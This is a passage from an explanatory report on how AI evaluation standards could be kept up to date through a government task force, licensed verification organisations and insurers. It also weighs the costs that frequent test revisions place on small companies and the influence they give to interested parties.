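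Paskov and colleagues list other ways the plan could go wrong. The task force might struggle to match industry salaries, or its procedures might be too slow. Extra requirements could discourage new evaluators from entering the field or trying new methods. The standards could also make people feel safer than they are, especially since it would be hard to measure whether the standards worked.

### Verification organisations

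US lawmakers have shown more interest in independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe several recent laws. In September 2026, California created a system for designating these organisations but doesn't require developers to use them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five organisations. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

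Trout and colleagues describe some proposals in which each testing organisation would write the standard it tests products against. An organisation could then replace a test that doesn't work without waiting for a committee. The government could revoke an organisation's licence, and products that passed its tests would gain some legal protection.

But developers could also look for the organisation with the easiest test, as software vendors did with Common Criteria laboratories. Kalkar and colleagues draw the same lesson from the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, a bank that didn't get a top credit rating from one agency could go to another. Their compulsory fund would take this choice away from developers. The fund's administrator would then have to reward organisations for improving their tests, since developers would no longer be the organisations' customers. Many of the bodies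 in this plan, including the administrator, don't exist yet.

### Insurers

Insurers have helped to maintain safety standards before. In 1894, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because electrical equipment was creating a new fire risk. UL's standards were voluntary, but building codes later referred to some of them. In 1996, for example, UL introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous electrical arcs, and three years later the US electrical code required such devices. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 a year in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The devices may explain only part of this decline, because much else changed over that period.

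Under one proposal for AI, insurers would require performance tests or red teaming about once a quarter and a full audit every year. The audit could have two rounds, with time to fix problems in between. Like the insurers behind IIHS, these insurers would pay for the losses that a bad test missed.

The evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which losses at insured German companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security.

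Claims can also take a year or more to influence an insurer's decisions, and the AI systems may have changed by then. The most serious risks, such as biological attacks or loss of control, would need special institutions and perhaps government support. Insurers are therefore better placed to maintain tests for customer-service agents than tests for catastrophic risks.

### What frequent change costs

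When a test changes, old and new scores are no longer comparable. The body that maintains the standard can reduce this problem by running both versions on the same models for one round, which shows how far the scores shift. This roughly doubles the amount of testing in that round, and it works only if the old test still gives meaningful results.

Frequent revisions are hardest on small companies. Suppose each revision takes 15 working days to study and implement. Quarterly revisions would then take 60 days a year, which is nearly 3% of working time at a company with ten employees but only about 0.03% at one with 1,000. Software that can test any model, which Paskov and colleagues recommend, would reduce this work. So would making all non-urgent revisions on one fixed date each year.

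Frequent revision also gives more influence to whoever can attend every meeting, which usually means large companies. Testing companies also have an interest in the outcome. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that experts ranked specifications for top-level red teaming second for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. Three of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and helped design the study, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation.

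The ranking may well be right, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. But a committee that revises its tests every quarter can't easily arrange such a review for each change. It could at least pay independent members for their time and publish who proposed each revision and the reasons for it.
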